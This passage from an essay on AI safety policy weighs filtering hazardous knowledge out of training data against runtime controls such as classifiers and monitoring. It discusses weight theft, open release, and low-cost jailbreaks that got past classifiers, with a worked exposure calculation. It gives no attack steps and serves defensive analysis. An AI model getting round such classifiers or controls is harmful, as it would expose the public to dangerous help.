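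Its meaning is also open to dispute, because the models with less hazardous knowledge had trained on wrong answers, which is different from never having trained on the subject. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models, which had seen very little medicine, learned to refuse health questions better than an unfiltered model did, though they had trouble telling one medical field from another. A model may be able to refuse a whole subject without knowing much about it, but some knowledge may help it tell which virology questions to refuse and which to answer.

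### When control is not enough

Token Inoculation assumes that the model stays on the provider's servers. Lee and colleagues leave adversaries who hold the weights out of their threat model, and say that an open release would need further defences in the weights. The same limit applies to every runtime control.

Theft has much the same effect as an open release. Anthropic says a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights, but it did not think such states were prioritising this. OpenAI's precautions for Astra include encrypting its checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Encryption keeps a stolen file unreadable unless the thief also gets the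 key.

A rough calculation shows why theft can matter more than the quality of the filters. Let a be the harmful help available through the service, b the help available from the bare weights, and q the probability that the weights leave the provider's control:

expected exposure = (1 − q) · a + q · b

Suppose b is 1, the controls reduce a to 0.01, and q is 5%. The total is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595

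and 84% of it comes from theft. Filters ten times better would reduce the total by only 14%. Halving q would reduce it by about 42%, and halving the harmful help that the weights can give, with or without filters, would halve it. For an open release q is 1, so the filters make no difference at all. The numbers are invented, and the formula treats all attackers alike, although someone able to steal a leading model is probably more dangerous than an ordinary customer.

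Controls can also fail while the weights are secure on the server. Rathi and Radford argue that safeguards added after pretraining commit developers to a continuing contest with attackers, and they point to jailbreaks that took few resources and got past classifiers on commercial models. They wrote in February 2026, before Fable 5, whose test results suggest that classifiers have become much harder to defeat. The UK AI Security Institute's findings show that the contest continues, but the provider of a served model can at least repair a filter after it fails.

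Who holds the weights therefore largely settles which approach makes sense:

| Who holds the weights | What runtime controls can do | What this implies for harmful knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Only the provider | Filter, monitor, suspend accounts and improve after failures | Keeping it can be reasonable if the controls are strong and the benefits large |
| The provider, with customers fine-tuning through an API | The same, but the weights vary and each version needs testing | Stronger reason to remove what customers don't need |
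| A thief | Nothing, unless the file is still encrypted | Only what the weights lack is out of reach |
| Anyone who downloads them | Nothing that the user can't omit | Remove it or keep it out before release |

A provider can rarely be certain that only its staff will ever be able to copy a model, since the weights may be stolen later. But it can treat subjects differently. Detailed methods for making a pathogen more dangerous are useful to few customers and appear in relatively few documents, so filtering them out of the training data makes the model little less useful and protects against theft as well as jailbreaks. Finding flaws in software is a broad skill that draws on ordinary programming, and many defenders need it. Removing it would make the model worse at much of its intended work, so the provider has more reason to control how the skill is used and spend heavily on protecting the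 weights.
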